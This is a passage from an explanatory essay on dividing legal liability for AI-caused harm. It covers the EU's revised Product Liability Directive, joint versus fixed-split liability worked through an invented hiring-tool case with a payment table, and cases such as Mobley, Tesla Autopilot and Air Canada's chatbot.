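The EU's revised Product Liability Directive addresses cases where several companies blame one another. Member states must put it into national law by 9 December 2026, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. It counts software as a product and treats the provider of an AI system as its manufacturer. An injured person has to prove the defect, the damage and the link between them, but not that anybody was careless.

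If two or more companies are liable for the same damage, the injured person can collect the full amount from any one of them, a rule called joint and several liability. That company may then try to recover part of the money from the others under national law. A company cannot use a contract to reduce what it owes the injured person, although a manufacturer can agree not to seek repayment from a small software supplier. Courts can order a defendant to disclose evidence and presume a defect if it refuses, so a company that cannot produce its test records is in a worse position.

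The Directive would rarely help a rejected job applicant. It covers death, physical injury, medically recognised psychological harm, and damage to private property or data, but not discrimination by itself. It also would not usually cover the retailer, which only uses the tool. The applicant would have to rely mainly on discrimination law, where national rules on dividing responsibility differ.

### A worked example with the lab, vendor and retailer

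In an invented case, 300 rejected applicants for shop jobs win €300,000 under a law that can make the vendor, the retailer and the lab all liable. The court assigns 50% of the fault to the vendor because it advertised the tool for any job but tested it only on office jobs. It assigns 30% to the retailer because its recruiter noticed older applicants at the bottom of every list and nobody acted, and 20% to the lab because it did not disclose a known weakness in reading CVs.

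Under a fixed split, each company owes only its own percentage, but under joint liability the applicants collect the full €300,000 from the retailer, which then asks the other two companies for their shares. The table shows how much each company has paid at the end.

| Situation | Lab | Vendor | Retailer | Applicants receive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed split, all three can pay | €60,000 | €150,000 | €90,000 | €300,000 |
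| Fixed split, vendor bankrupt | €60,000 | €0 | €90,000 | €150,000 |
| Joint liability, all three can pay | €60,000 | €150,000 | €90,000 | €300,000 |
| Joint liability, vendor bankrupt | €60,000 | €0 | €240,000 | €300,000 |
| Joint liability, contract caps what the vendor owes the retailer at €20,000 | €60,000 | €20,000 | €220,000 | €300,000 |

The two rules give the same result while everyone can pay. If the vendor goes bankrupt, a fixed split leaves the applicants €150,000 short, while joint liability moves that loss to the retailer. Some legal systems would instead divide the vendor's missing share between the other two in proportion to their fault, so the lab would pay €120,000 and the retailer €180,000.

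### Does the threat of a lawsuit fill the gaps?

A company that expects to pay for a failure has a reason to give someone the job of preventing it. Joint liability strengthens that reason for the retailer. The vendor's bankruptcy would cost the retailer €150,000 under joint liability and nothing under a fixed split, so a careful retailer would ask to see the vendor's tests and insurance before buying. *Mobley* may have a similar effect on vendors that used to assume only their customers could be sued over hiring decisions.

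The opposing view is that companies will shift the cost and leave the gap in place. In the last row of the table, the vendor caused half of the harm but paid less than 7% of the compensation, so it has little reason to start testing on shop applicants. A large vendor can put such a cap in its standard terms, and a retailer with four shops will probably sign. A national chain can also make a small vendor promise to cover all the chain's losses. In both cases, the company that pays may be the one with less bargaining power. In *AI Hiring Tools Under Fire*, the law firm Smith, Gambrell & Russell expects *Mobley* to raise the risk of disputes over such promises, along with claims against the employers themselves.

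Settlements can also hide the gap. Tesla settled another fatal Autopilot case, over the death of Walter Huang, for an undisclosed sum just before trial. A family may be right to prefer a settlement to years of appeals, but other drivers and carmakers learn less from it. The Key Largo trial, by contrast, put internal Tesla evidence before a jury, according to the electric-vehicle site Electrek.

The opposing view is more convincing about who ends up paying, since the companies can agree to almost anything among themselves. Liability can still help assign owners, but its effect depends on the contract. The vendor and the retailer could match payments to the rows of their responsibility charts, so that each pays for its own neglect. The vendor would cover harm that results from its failure to run tests, and the retailer would cover harm from using the tool on jobs outside the vendor's tests.

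The three cases give little direct evidence for either view. None of the rulings requires a company to name an owner, and the C$812 that Air Canada was ordered to pay would hardly cover one day of checking a chatbot's answers. Air Canada may have worried more about the publicity than about the order.

### Harm that never reaches a ruling

Cases that reach a verdict are an unusual sample. Fortune reports that many similar claims against Tesla had been dismissed or settled, and this one reached a verdict partly because Tesla turned down the $60 million offer. A ruling is good evidence of which arguments persuaded a particular judge or jury under one country's law, but poor evidence of how often injured people get compensation or how fault usually divides. The jury had no formula for the 33% share of fault, and another jury could have chosen 20% or 50% on the same evidence.

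Claimants also decide which relationships a court examines. Moffatt claimed only against the airline, so the tribunal did not consider the responsibility of whoever built the chatbot. Mobley sued only the vendor, so Judge Lin has not had to divide responsibility between Workday and an employer, the question the hiring tool's vendor and retailer would most want answered.

Many people harmed by an AI system will never sue because they do not know that one was involved. Mobley had a clue because he applied for a customer service job at 12:55 a.m. and received a rejection less than an hour later. An applicant whom the same software rejected at 3 p.m. would have had no reason to suspect that AI was involved.
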